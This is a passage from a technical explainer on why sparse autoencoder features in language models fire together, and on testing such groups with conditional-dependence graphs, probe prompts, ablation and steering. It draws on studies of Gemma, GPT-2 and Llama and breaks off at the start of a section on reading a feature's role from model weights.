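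Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer a reason why features that fire together should have similar directions. They trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. Each word gets a direction in a space with far fewer dimensions than there are words. Every word present adds to the reconstruction of every other word, in proportion to the dot product of their directions. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, giving them similar directions lets each help reconstruct the other. In 81% of test passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better with the passage's other words present than without them.

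This effect depended on how tightly the network had to compress. Related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, though the clusters returned when training penalised large weights. Language models are much more complicated, so this mechanism is plausible but has not been shown to cause the groups in Gemma.

Similar directions can also arise without co-occurrence. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict where one US city lies relative to another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated in the data. The network still learned city vectors arranged like a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

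The reverse also happens in autoencoders. After complete absorption, two features with partly aligned directions never fire on the same token. The sparsity penalty probably also discourages near-duplicates from firing together, since one feature could replace both. Such features might still fire in many of the same 256-token blocks, so agreement between co-activation and geometry at that scale doesn't imply agreement token by token. As *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out, cosine similarity measures whether two features write in similar directions, not whether they are active on the same tokens.

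### Links that survive when other features are accounted for

The two code features had a lift of 100 only because both were confined to code. If the autoencoder also has a feature that fires on every code token, that feature completely explains the link. When it is active, knowing whether one of the two fired doesn't help predict whether the other did, so the two are conditionally independent given that feature. A conditional-dependence graph joins two features only if a link remains after accounting for the other features.

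Nodewise LASSO is a way to estimate such a graph. For each feature $i$, it predicts the activation $a_{ti}$ on token $t$ from the activations of the other features by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(a_{ti} - \sum_{j\neq i}\beta_{ij}\,a_{tj}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}|\beta_{ij}|,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and the activations have had their means subtracted. The penalty $\lambda$ sets most of the weights $\beta_{ij}$ to exactly zero, and each remaining weight is a possible link. In the code example, the general code feature would get a positive weight and the other specific feature would get zero.

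*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* proves that this approach recovers the right graph for sparse networks of normally distributed variables, under certain conditions and given enough data. SAE activations aren't normally distributed, so the proof doesn't cover them. They violate the knockoffs' normality assumption for the same reason.

An informal experiment applied the method to a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. Fitting every feature against all the others would take a lot of compute, so the experimenter first narrowed the candidates for each feature to those most strongly correlated with it. The experimenter then kept a link between two features only if each helped predict the other.

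The experimenter repeated the procedure on 30 random samples of web text. For each sample, the experimenter also made a null version by shuffling each feature's activations separately. This preserved how often each feature fired but broke any connection between features.

| Samples in which a link appears, at least | Links in the real data | Links in the shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
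| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 |

When a link had to appear only once to count, the shuffled data produced almost as many links as the real data, so about 96% of them could be noise. Requiring a second appearance reduced that estimate to about 3.5%. The 302 links found in every sample connected only 227 features. Some of these features formed small groups with an obvious theme, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be". The strength of a link was only weakly related to the cosine similarity of the two features' directions.

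Shuffling each feature separately gives a lenient null model. It removes all dependence between features, including dependence due to shared topics, so a link stronger than those in the shuffled data is probably real but may still be indirect. Preselection adds to this problem because the regression can account only for the candidates that preselection keeps. If the general code feature isn't among them, or the autoencoder never learned one, the two specific features will still appear linked.

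Near-duplicate features cause the opposite error. When two features carry almost the same information, LASSO tends to give one a weight and set the other's to zero, and a different sample may reverse the choice. A real link can then appear in too few samples to pass the test.

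## What groups of co-activating features represent

Knowing that a group of features fires together doesn't explain why. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (LessWrong, 20 December 2024), Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for such groups in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B and tried to interpret them. They found clusters with quite different explanations, and more recent work has changed the interpretation of some of them.

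### How the study found its clusters

For GPT-2 Small, the study used autoencoders of seven widths, from 768 to 49,152 features. For Gemma 2 2B, it used Gemma Scope. The method had four steps:

1. Count how often each pair of features fires on the same token. In GPT-2 Small, a feature counts as firing only if its activation is above 1.5, which removes weak, noisy activations.
2. Score each pair by Jaccard similarity and link the pairs in a graph.
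3. Remove the weakest links, raising the cutoff until no connected cluster has more than 200 features.
4. Find texts that activate a cluster and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to its activations on them. PCA finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, so a person can view the points in two or three dimensions.

In Gemma, so many features fired together on the start token that only a very high cutoff could break up the graph. Clarke and colleagues therefore left out the special tokens.

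Most features had no remaining links, and a small fraction formed clusters. Many pairs fired together less often than chance would predict, and some more often. Wider autoencoders had lower rates of joint firing and smaller clusters. Clarke and colleagues suggest that small autoencoders have to combine coarse features, such as "red" and "circle", while larger ones can learn a single feature for "red circle".

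Part of the fall occurs because the average feature fires less often in a wider autoencoder. If 30 features fire on every token, the average density is 3.9% at a width of 768 and 0.06% at 49,152. Two independent features of average density would fire together about 1,500 times per million tokens in the narrow autoencoder and less than once in the wide one. The study accounts for this by comparing each pair's co-activation rate with the rate expected by chance, and pairs that exceeded the chance rate also became rarer.

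Cluster sizes are harder to compare across autoencoders because each autoencoder has its own cutoff, and because the limit of 200 features is a quarter of the narrowest autoencoder but only 0.4% of the widest. An isolated feature may not be statistically independent of the others, since isolation only means that all its links fell below the cutoff.

Absorption can also reduce co-activation without making features independent. One Gemma cluster fires on number words from "two" to "ten" but not on "one". A separate feature for "one" was the closest feature to the direction that a linear probe found for number words, but it rarely fired with the cluster. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption is the reason. Absorption increases with width, so it may also explain some of the shrinkage.

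Later researchers have used other rules to form groups. *Anatomy of Post-Training* keeps the top 1% of feature pairs by normalised mutual information, uses an algorithm to find tightly linked communities among them, and discards communities with fewer than four features, leaving 814 groups. With this rule, one large group can't determine the cutoff for all the others, as it can with a limit on cluster size. But the rule keeps 1% of the pairs even if the features are unrelated, so the number of groups isn't evidence of how much structure there is.

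### "Some of", "all of" and "most of"

The first of three clusters that Clarke and colleagues describe in detail comes from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and fires on the token " of" in phrases about amounts. One feature, the hub, fires in every case. The others fire in different combinations:

| Phrase | Features active besides the hub |
|---|---|
| "one of" | none |
| "one of five" | "one of a number" |
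| "some of" | "some of" |
| "all of" | "all of" |
| "each of", "both of" | "one of a number" and "all of" |
| "most of" | "some of" and "all of" |

The relative strengths of the features matter as well as which features are active together. The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. A tester could have predicted this from the two labels alone, so the features keep their separate meanings while also marking amounts that neither label describes.

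The second row of the table is doubtful. In "just one of five members", "five" comes after " of", so it can't affect the activation on " of". The feature must be responding to something earlier, perhaps "just". Clarke and colleagues sorted the texts by searching for number words anywhere in the excerpt, and they say the distinction between "one of" and "one of five" is the least clear in the cluster.

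This example came from looking through PCA plots of clusters with five to seven features, so it doesn't show how common such clusters are. The cluster's interpretation and illustration also rely on the same kind of text, so new phrases would provide a fairer test. If the two features mark a scale from some to all, "half of" should activate both and "nearly all of" should activate mainly the second. "None of" would also be useful to test because the scale makes no clear prediction for it.

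The mixing also depends on the autoencoder. The standard one for this layer has an L0 of about 80. In another with an L0 of 22, Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster with more distinct categories and less sign of features combining.

### The days of the week

The second cluster has eight features and comes from layer 0 of GPT-2 Small. Seven of them fire on one day of the week each. The eighth fires on any day of the week that has no leading space, though it looks like another Tuesday feature on Neuronpedia because its top examples there mostly contain "Tuesday". For example, the Friday feature fires without the eighth on " Friday", but both fire at about the same strength when the leading space is removed.

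A label based on the top examples would have missed this, but 14 probe prompts, one for each day with a leading space and one without, would find it. Clarke and colleagues noticed the pattern partly because the supposed Tuesday feature kept firing alongside features for other days in the cluster. They found similar hubs for months without a leading space, for British and American spellings, and for singular and plural nationalities such as "German" and "Germans".

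Each day's feature fires more strongly on the full name than on an abbreviation such as " Fri". Clarke and colleagues suggest that the strength may represent certainty about the day. It can't represent certainty based on the rest of the sentence, because the autoencoder's input is the vector before the model's first layer, which contains information only about the token and its position. Any uncertainty would have to come from the token itself. " Fri", for example, can begin words other than "Friday".

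When Clarke and colleagues applied PCA to the cluster, the days formed a ring in calendar order. The tokens without a leading space formed a separate ring inside the outermost one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had already found a ring of days in GPT-2 Small by a different method. They grouped features with similar decoder directions, rebuilt each activation vector from only the features in one group, and applied PCA to the results. Days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle.

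### When several features describe one circle

A single direction can't represent a circle, because a circle needs two dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a representation with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into simpler parts. They consider splits into parts that are independent, as latitude and longitude might be, and splits into parts that never occur together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

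Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so they measure how close a representation comes to each. If $y$ is a token's position in the plane, and $a$ and $b$ are its coordinates after a rotation, the two scores are

$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\varepsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot y + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot y+c)^2]}\Big).$$

The separability index $S$ is the minimum mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations, so it is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1. An irreducible representation has a high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$. Seven equally common points spaced evenly around a circle would have a mixture index of 2/7, or about 0.29, because the best band contains two of them.

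Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combination of the two scores. Engels and colleagues had already found the circles by eye. They don't know why so few of the other high-scoring groups were interpretable.

The sparsity penalty explains why an autoencoder would use many features for a two-dimensional circle. With features along two axes, most points would require two features to fire at once, but with a feature pointing at each day, one is enough. The day features are therefore unlikely to fire together, and a co-activation graph might not connect them at all. In Clarke and colleagues' cluster, the connections run through the hub. Their months cluster lacks the autoencoder's May feature because that feature was isolated.

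In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) generalize this observation. A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape such as a circle. An autoencoder can capture one with a small, fixed group of features that fire together, or tile it with features that each cover one region and seldom fire together. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a wasteful mixture of the two that they call dilution, with many partly redundant features covering each shape.

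To find the groups, they fit an Ising model, a tool from physics. Each feature $i$ has a state $s_i$, which is 1 if it fires and −1 if it doesn't, and the probability of a set of states is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the link between features $i$ and $j$ after accounting for the others. It is positive for features that fire together and negative for features that exclude each other, so a strong coupling of either sign can place two features in the same group. As with nodewise LASSO, a shared topic with no feature of its own can still link two features.

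Bhalla and colleagues tested five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three families most clearly. Pearson correlation and decoder similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, separated them less clearly. The test was small and used features selected with known labels, but the result is a reason not to rely on decoder directions alone.

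The choice of text also affects whether mutual exclusion can be detected. Suppose there are seven features, one for each day of the week, and each fires on 100 tokens in a corpus of a million, with no two ever firing together. If the features fired independently, each pair would be expected to fire together only 0.01 times in the whole corpus, but about 14 times among the 700 tokens that name a day. The absence of joint firings is therefore strong evidence of exclusion only on those 700 tokens.

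*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) selects features for a ring of months without using co-activation. A feature must fire on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. This rule could have included an isolated feature for May.

### Is the ring continuous, and does the model use it?

If the ring represented time continuously, a point between Monday and Tuesday might mean late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" moved the representation towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B. However, clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy",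 caused shifts of similar size.

They also moved the representation up to halfway towards the next day and asked the model to predict an hour. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The gaps in the ring therefore do not seem to represent the time of day.

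Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days of the week as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They base this partly on the finding that the model's later activity changes little near each day's state and quickly between states, but they acknowledge that researchers don't fully understand what such stable regions mean. Days are also discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous concepts such as colour or temperature.

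Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the ring by changing a day's position on it in problems such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the change affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector at that token. Although GPT-2 has a ring of days, it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as guessing would, so it apparently can't do arithmetic with the ring.

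The ring may not be where the calculation happens, even in a model that can do the arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model uses the same base-10 method for ordinary sums. The two findings are compatible, since the model could get the starting month from the ring without using the ring to add.

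The circle may come from the text itself. Prieto and colleagues recorded which month names appeared in each passage of a Wikipedia corpus. PCA on these records, with no neural network, arranged the months in a circle because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages.

### Different uses of "how"

The third cluster consists of five features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that fire mainly on the word "how". One fires most strongly when "how" introduces a degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". Another fires most strongly in questions such as "How did you guys meet?", and two more fire on descriptions of manner, as in "how doctors can ethically use".

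On texts between these extremes, several features fire at once, mostly those for the nearest uses. For example, "how I train you" could be part of a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the mixture may represent the model's uncertainty about the meaning. They found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B for the possessive apostrophe, where features for named people, generic people and objects blend into one another.

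These examples don't establish that ambiguity causes the mixture. Clarke and colleagues picked points along a PCA axis and then judged the texts in the middle harder to classify. A reader also sees the words after "how", while the model at that token has only the text up to that point. "You don't realise how" could continue with "tough this is" or "this works", so a sentence that is clear to a reader may still be ambiguous at that token.

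The model's predictions would provide an independent measure of ambiguity. After "how", a high probability for adjectives such as "difficult" suggests degree, and a high probability for "to" suggests manner. If mixed activation reflects uncertainty, the features should be most evenly mixed when the predictions are most evenly split between the two meanings. Adding earlier text that settles the meaning should leave only one feature active.

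Gupta and colleagues found a different pattern for uncertainty about days. They gave Llama prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and read the activation at the final full stop. As the stated odds became more even, the representation stayed near one day and moved towards the centre of the ring, instead of moving to a point between the two days. An autoencoder with one feature per day might therefore show one weak activation instead of a mixture of two. This is a guess, because they didn't use an autoencoder, but it suggests that a model can be uncertain even when its features don't co-activate.

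### Five explanations for a co-activating pair

Once a tester has ruled out chance and dense features, a link between two features has at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts occur together in text | Features for questions and for software, in a corpus full of programming forums | Each feature fires alone on texts that contain only its own concept |
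| The features mark parts of one meaning | "Friday" and the missing leading space | Changing one part changes only one feature, and the parts predict the combination |
| The text is ambiguous | Two uses of "how" | Earlier text that settles the meaning silences one feature |
| The features are duplicates | Two features for plural nouns | No probe prompt separates them, and their decoder directions are nearly the same |
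| Both belong to one multi-dimensional representation | Neighbouring shades of a colour | Each feature covers part of a range, with overlaps between neighbours, and the group reconstructs an ordered shape |

The first explanation is the only one that depends mainly on the corpus, so changing the corpus is a good way to test it. If two concepts almost always appear together, the autoencoder may also fail to learn a clean feature for either. In an analysis of artificial data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) identifies a level of co-occurrence beyond which its training method no longer recovers every planted concept.

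Features that appear to be duplicates need testing on more than their top examples. Clarke and colleagues found three features in Gemma 2 2B whose top examples all contained the word "first". On a custom set with equal numbers of each ordinal word, one feature fired most strongly on "first", while the other two fired about equally on all the ordinals. Those two may still duplicate each other, but the feature that favors "first" is not a duplicate of either.

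Some pairs fit more than one row. Bhalla and colleagues found some features that fire on years with a particular final digit and others that carry information about the decade. A year such as 1987 could activate one of each. These features mark parts of one meaning, but they also belong to a multi-dimensional representation of time. Similarly, the "some of" and "all of" features could be two parts of a meaning or the two ends of a scale. For these pairs, a tester may learn more by predicting activations on new phrases than by choosing one category.

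### A two-by-two test on French and legal text

Suppose a feature labelled "French" and another labelled "legal" often fire together in a corpus that contains many French court rulings. They might respond to separate concepts that the corpus happens to combine, or the "legal" feature might respond specifically to French legal text. These explanations are hard to tell apart using this corpus because it contains too little French text on other subjects.

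A two-by-two design creates the missing combinations. The tester collects 25 prompts for each of four cells and counts how many activate the "legal" feature. These results are invented:

| | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 22 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Other | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The feature fires on 88% of the French legal texts but only 24% of the English ones, with Wilson intervals of 70% to 96% and 11% to 43%. Most of the legal texts it misses are in English. A tester who ignored language would see only that the feature fires on 28 of the 50 legal texts and 1 of the other 50, giving a sensitivity of 0.56 and a specificity of 0.98. The label would then look reasonable, because the feature would seem to be a legal feature that misses some texts.

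It isn't a French feature either, since it fires on only one French text about another subject. It responds to the combination. The size of this effect is the difference that French makes to legal texts minus the difference it makes to other texts:

$$(0.88 - 0.24) - (0.04 - 0) = 0.60$$

The standard error is about 0.11, so chance is a poor explanation. If language made no difference, both terms would be close to zero.

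The same prompts also explain the link between the "legal" and "French" features. Suppose the "French" feature fires on all 50 French texts and no English ones. The two features then fire together on 23 texts, while chance predicts 50 × 29/100, or 14.5, so the lift is about 1.6. If the "legal" feature had fired on exactly the 50 legal texts, the observed and expected counts would both be 25, and the lift would be 1. Using equal numbers of texts for each combination of language and topic removes the association between French and law that existed in the corpus, so any remaining link needs another explanation.

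The French and English prompts have to match in everything but language. French court rulings and American contracts also differ in format and legal system. Translations are better, and European Union regulations are convenient because they exist in both languages. The other texts should also be translations of each other. The tester should compare token counts too, because a tokeniser built mainly for English tends to split French into more tokens. The six English texts that activated the feature should be checked for French terms, since legal English contains some, such as "force majeure" and "voir dire".

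A feature can respond to a combination without representing it as a single concept. Suppose legal text adds 2 to the encoder's score, French adds 1.5, and the feature fires above 3. The feature then fires only when both are present, giving a score of 3.5. Reading the scores before the activation function would reveal this, because French would raise them by the same amount in legal and other texts. If the feature instead represented French legal text as a single concept, French would raise the scores much more in legal texts, though "legal" would be the wrong label in either case.

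"French legal text" is a better label, but any revised label needs testing on new prompts. Legal texts in Spanish and German would be good near misses. If the feature fires on them too, it may respond to legal text in any language except English.

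## Testing whether a co-activating group affects the model's output

The two-by-two test shows what makes the "French" and "legal" features fire, but not what the model does with them. Later layers might use both features, one of them or neither. Suppose features A and B always fire together, with activations $a$ and $b$ both equal to 5, and the model then gives some next token a score of 10. The table lists five rules that would produce this score, where $c$ is the activation of another feature that always fires at 5 alongside A and B.

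| Rule for the score | Change after removing A | Change after removing B | Change after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| $a + b$ | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| $2\min(a, b)$ | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| $2\max(a, b)$ | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| $2c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five rules give the same score on ordinary text, so no amount of co-activation data can distinguish them. Under the rule $2c$, the model uses neither A nor B, which a tester can detect by removing both. Removing both has the same effect under the other four rules, so the tester also has to remove each feature separately to learn whether the model needs both or can work with either one.

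*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If a model's activations never vary in some direction on the observed text, that text gives no information about how a change in that direction would affect the output. Removing A while B stays active is such a change.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method selected and ranked 39 features for the task, using only activations and outputs. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after their main analysis, so it doesn't show how often a feature's rank and its effect on the output are mismatched.

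The model's gradients are a better guide. If a feature with decoder direction $d$ has activation $a_t$ on token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation vector there, removing the feature changes the output by about

$$-\sum_t a_t\, d\cdot g_t.$$

One backward pass gives all the gradients for a prompt. Across four model-autoencoder pairs, the gradient-based estimate had the right sign for 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe had the right sign for only 17% to 35%, probably partly because the probe used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that fired only on earlier tokens.

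### Ablation, steering and the reconstruction error

An ablation tests whether the model relied on a feature for a particular prompt. Steering tests what the feature can do when a researcher raises its activation, sometimes to a level it wouldn't reach on that prompt. Neither method shows what makes the feature fire, which was the difficulty with steering reasoning features.

To measure the effect of an ablation, researchers often compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after it, $p$ and $q$, using the KL divergence:

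$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If an ablation changes the probabilities of two possible tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. The number gives the size of the change but not its meaning. An ablation that turns "Beijing" into "Madrid" could have the same score as one that turns it into nonsense.

The ablation method can itself disturb the model. A tester who replaces the original vector $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ discards whatever the reconstruction error contained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), replacing the layer-2 vectors of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, even with no features removed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so the loss rose from about 3.2 to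 3.7. *Tokenized SAEs* divides the added loss by the original loss, which gives an increase of about 15% here. Pythia-70M is a tiny model and the autoencoder was an early one, so this figure doesn't carry over to newer autoencoders.

A tester can avoid the problem by subtracting the chosen features from the original vector:

$$x' = x - \sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of features to remove. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses this method, and Guo and colleagues also keep the error. The drawback is that the error may itself contain information about the concept, which then survives the ablation.

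Even a clean ablation can have little effect because the model has a substitute for the missing feature. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed features that each respond to a single word. The model's score for that word fell significantly in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, but many individual effects were small. For features that respond to ordinary nouns, the score fell by an average of 0.063, which lowers the odds of the word by about 6%. In one family of autoencoders, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues call such features locally redundant.

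### From one prompt to a component

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used co-activation to find groups of features, then tested the groups by ablation and steering. Deng and colleagues published the study at the ACL conference in July 2026. Most of their experiments used Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope autoencoders of 16,384 features, one for each layer. A typical prompt states the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then ends with "The capital city of China is". Their method has six steps:

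1. Run the prompt and record every feature's activation on every token except the start marker.
2. In each layer, keep any feature that is among the five strongest on at least one token.
3. Link a feature to one in the next layer if the Pearson correlation between their activations across the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
4. Remove features with a density above 0.01, along with any that have no links left.
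5. Split the remaining graph into components, which are groups of features connected by links.
6. Set all the features in a component to zero and measure the KL divergence between the model's original output and its new one.

For most prompts, only two or three components had a large effect. Country components tended to start in the first layer, while components for relations such as "capital city" were mostly in later layers.

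The correlations rest on very little data. The China prompt has about 32 tokens if each word and full stop counts as one. Two features that fire only on " China" in this prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, even if they respond to different things in other text. If one of them also fires on the next token at 40% of its strength on " China", the correlation is still 0.93. The example countries in the prompt help exclude more general features. A feature for country names that fired equally on all four would have a correlation of about 0.48 with a feature that fired on " China" alone, so the method wouldn't link them.

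Deng and colleagues also checked whether the same components appeared across prompts. The main China component was identical for the capital and currency prompts. They defined its final version as the features common to the prompts for all three facts. This rules out some effects specific to a single prompt, but all three prompts use similar sentences and the same example countries.

### From China to Nigeria

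To steer the model from China to Nigeria, Deng and colleagues set the China component to zero and amplified the Nigeria component. They raised each feature in the Nigeria component by a fixed fraction of that feature's highest recorded activation. They used a new question format, such as "What is the capital city of China? Answer directly (two words max)". The table shows the model's most likely next tokens when the question was about China's capital.

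| Components set to zero | Components amplified | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | Beijing 97% |
| China | none | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% |
| capital | none | "the" 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% |
| China | Nigeria | Abuja 87% |
| capital | language | Mandarin 35%, Chinese 28%, English 20% |
| China and capital | Nigeria and language | English 75% |
| China and capital | Nigeria and currency | Nigeria 43%, Naira 30% |

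Without the China component, the model still gave capital cities, but of other countries. Without the capital component, it no longer strongly favoured a capital and gave more weight to words such as "China" and "Shanghai". The two components therefore appear to contribute separately to the answer.

"Abuja" is much stronger evidence than "English". When Deng and colleagues asked about China's language and removed only the China component, the model already gave "English" a probability of 22%, so "English" is partly the model's default when it lacks a country. Hardly anything except information about Nigeria would lead the model to "Abuja".

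The scoring was somewhat generous. The model generated up to five tokens, and the answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted word anywhere. When Deng and colleagues steered the model from China's language to Nigeria's capital, "Lagos" had a probability of 73% and "Abuja" 23%. The full answer named both cities, so it counted as a success.

### Success rates on three tasks

The country task covered the capital, currency and language of ten countries. The other two tasks were to translate eleven English words into Spanish, French and German, and to transform eight verbs in five ways, such as giving the past tense or the first letter. In the table, "concept" means the country, word or verb, and "relation" means the fact, language or transformation.

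| Task and method | Concept steering | Relation steering | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, whole components | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, single strongest feature | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Word translation, whole components | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation, whole components | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Deng and colleagues obtained similar results for country facts on the larger Gemma 2 9B, with rates of 93%, 97% and 92%.

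Relation steering's average success rate of 23% for verbs combines 81% for the first letter, 31% for capitalisation, and zero for synonyms, antonyms and the past tense. Choosing a separate steering strength for each transformation raised the success rate for the past tense only to about 3%. Deng and colleagues suggest that a synonym depends too much on context for a component to promote it the way the Nigeria component promotes "Abuja". They think attention heads may represent these relations better.

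The country figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best on the same questions they reported. For concept steering, the best strength was 0.10 of each feature's maximum. Success was 87% at 0.05, 84% at 0.15 and only 22% at 0.25, so anyone applying the method to new questions would need to find a fairly narrow range. The relation figure reflects 56 successes in 60 cases.

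Deng and colleagues conclude from the single-feature comparison that the model represents concepts across groups of features. This is plausible, but steering a component also changes the model in many layers instead of one. The residual stream carries information forward, so some features in a component may represent the same information at successive layers. Deng and colleagues also don't report searching for the best steering strength for the single feature. At 0.10 of its maximum, one feature makes a much smaller total change than a whole component.

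A fairer comparison would use groups of the same size that the correlation step had not selected. For Nigeria, these could be other features that fire on the country's name in the same layers. If they steered the model just as well, the links would add little, and the steering result would show only that the features on " Nigeria" together contain enough information to identify the country. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used a related control when testing features for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. It compared each chosen set with a random set of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly its features fire. Removing the chosen sets lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, which was more than removing the matched random sets did.

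A component that controlled only its own concept should leave other answers intact when removed. Deng and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on all three tasks, which was 100% before any ablation:

| Source of the removed component | Accuracy on country facts | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
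| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

When Deng and colleagues removed a component that came from the task being tested, they left out questions about that component's own concept or relation. Removing a country component did almost no harm to performance on other questions. Removing the verb components hurt performance on everything, including questions about capitals, so the poor results from steering with them may partly reflect a loss of general function. The researchers put the model's reconstructed vectors back in at each layer, but the 100% scores suggest that this substitution alone did not affect answers to the easy questions.

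Deng and colleagues also relied on human judgement to choose the components. For country facts, they removed candidate components and selected those whose removal changed the answer most systematically. This failed for the other tasks, so they combined several influential components for each concept or relation. For the verbs, they used a different component for each combination of verb and transformation, because this gave the best steering results. They believe a simple algorithm could make these choices but haven't tested one. They also left out tasks that Gemma 2 2B couldn't do reliably, such as classifying animals, so the results apply only to facts and words the model handles well.

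The method also leaves out part of the mechanism. In early experiments, removing the dense features made the model's output incoherent, so the features that the 0.01 limit excludes matter. When Deng and colleagues tried the method on transcoders, steering between languages succeeded only 27% of the time. For some prompts, they could remove nearly all the strongest features without changing the answer. They attribute this partly to information in the reconstruction error.

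### When the labels don't name the concept

The feature labels in the China component mostly described China, but those in other components were often misleading. No feature in the components from prompts about Spain had a Neuronpedia label that mentioned Spain, but steering towards Spain still worked for 21 of 27 questions about other countries. Some components for "beautiful" included features with labels about Scotland, and some for translation languages included features with labels about programming.

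Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the features are polysemantic. The labels may also be wrong, or some features may have joined a component only because they fired on the same token in one prompt. Running probe prompts on each feature would help separate these explanations. A feature labelled "Scotland" that also fired on many texts about beauty would need a broader label. If it fired only on texts about Scotland, its place in the component would be questionable.

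Detection and fuzzing would not have revealed the Spain component, because they test whether a label predicts where one feature fires. Even a perfect score does not show what the feature contributes to an answer. A researcher who wanted to stop a model from discussing Spain and searched the labels for "Spain" would have missed a group of features that could control the answer.

Researchers' names for components also need testing. Steering towards the past tense of "sink" produced "sought" from one verb and "slid" from another. Deng and colleagues suggest that the "sink" component may represent words that begin with "s". A tester could check this by ablating the component while the model answers questions about "sail" and "drown". The ablation should affect "drown" more if the component represents sinking, and "sail" more if it represents the letter.

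### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe a feature's role without running any text. (This is Zhi-Hong Deng, who did not work on the co-activation study.) They multiply the feature's encoder and decoder directions by the model's own weights:

| Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Encoder direction with the token embeddings | Which input tokens activate the feature |
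| Decoder direction with the output weights | Which next tokens the feature promotes |
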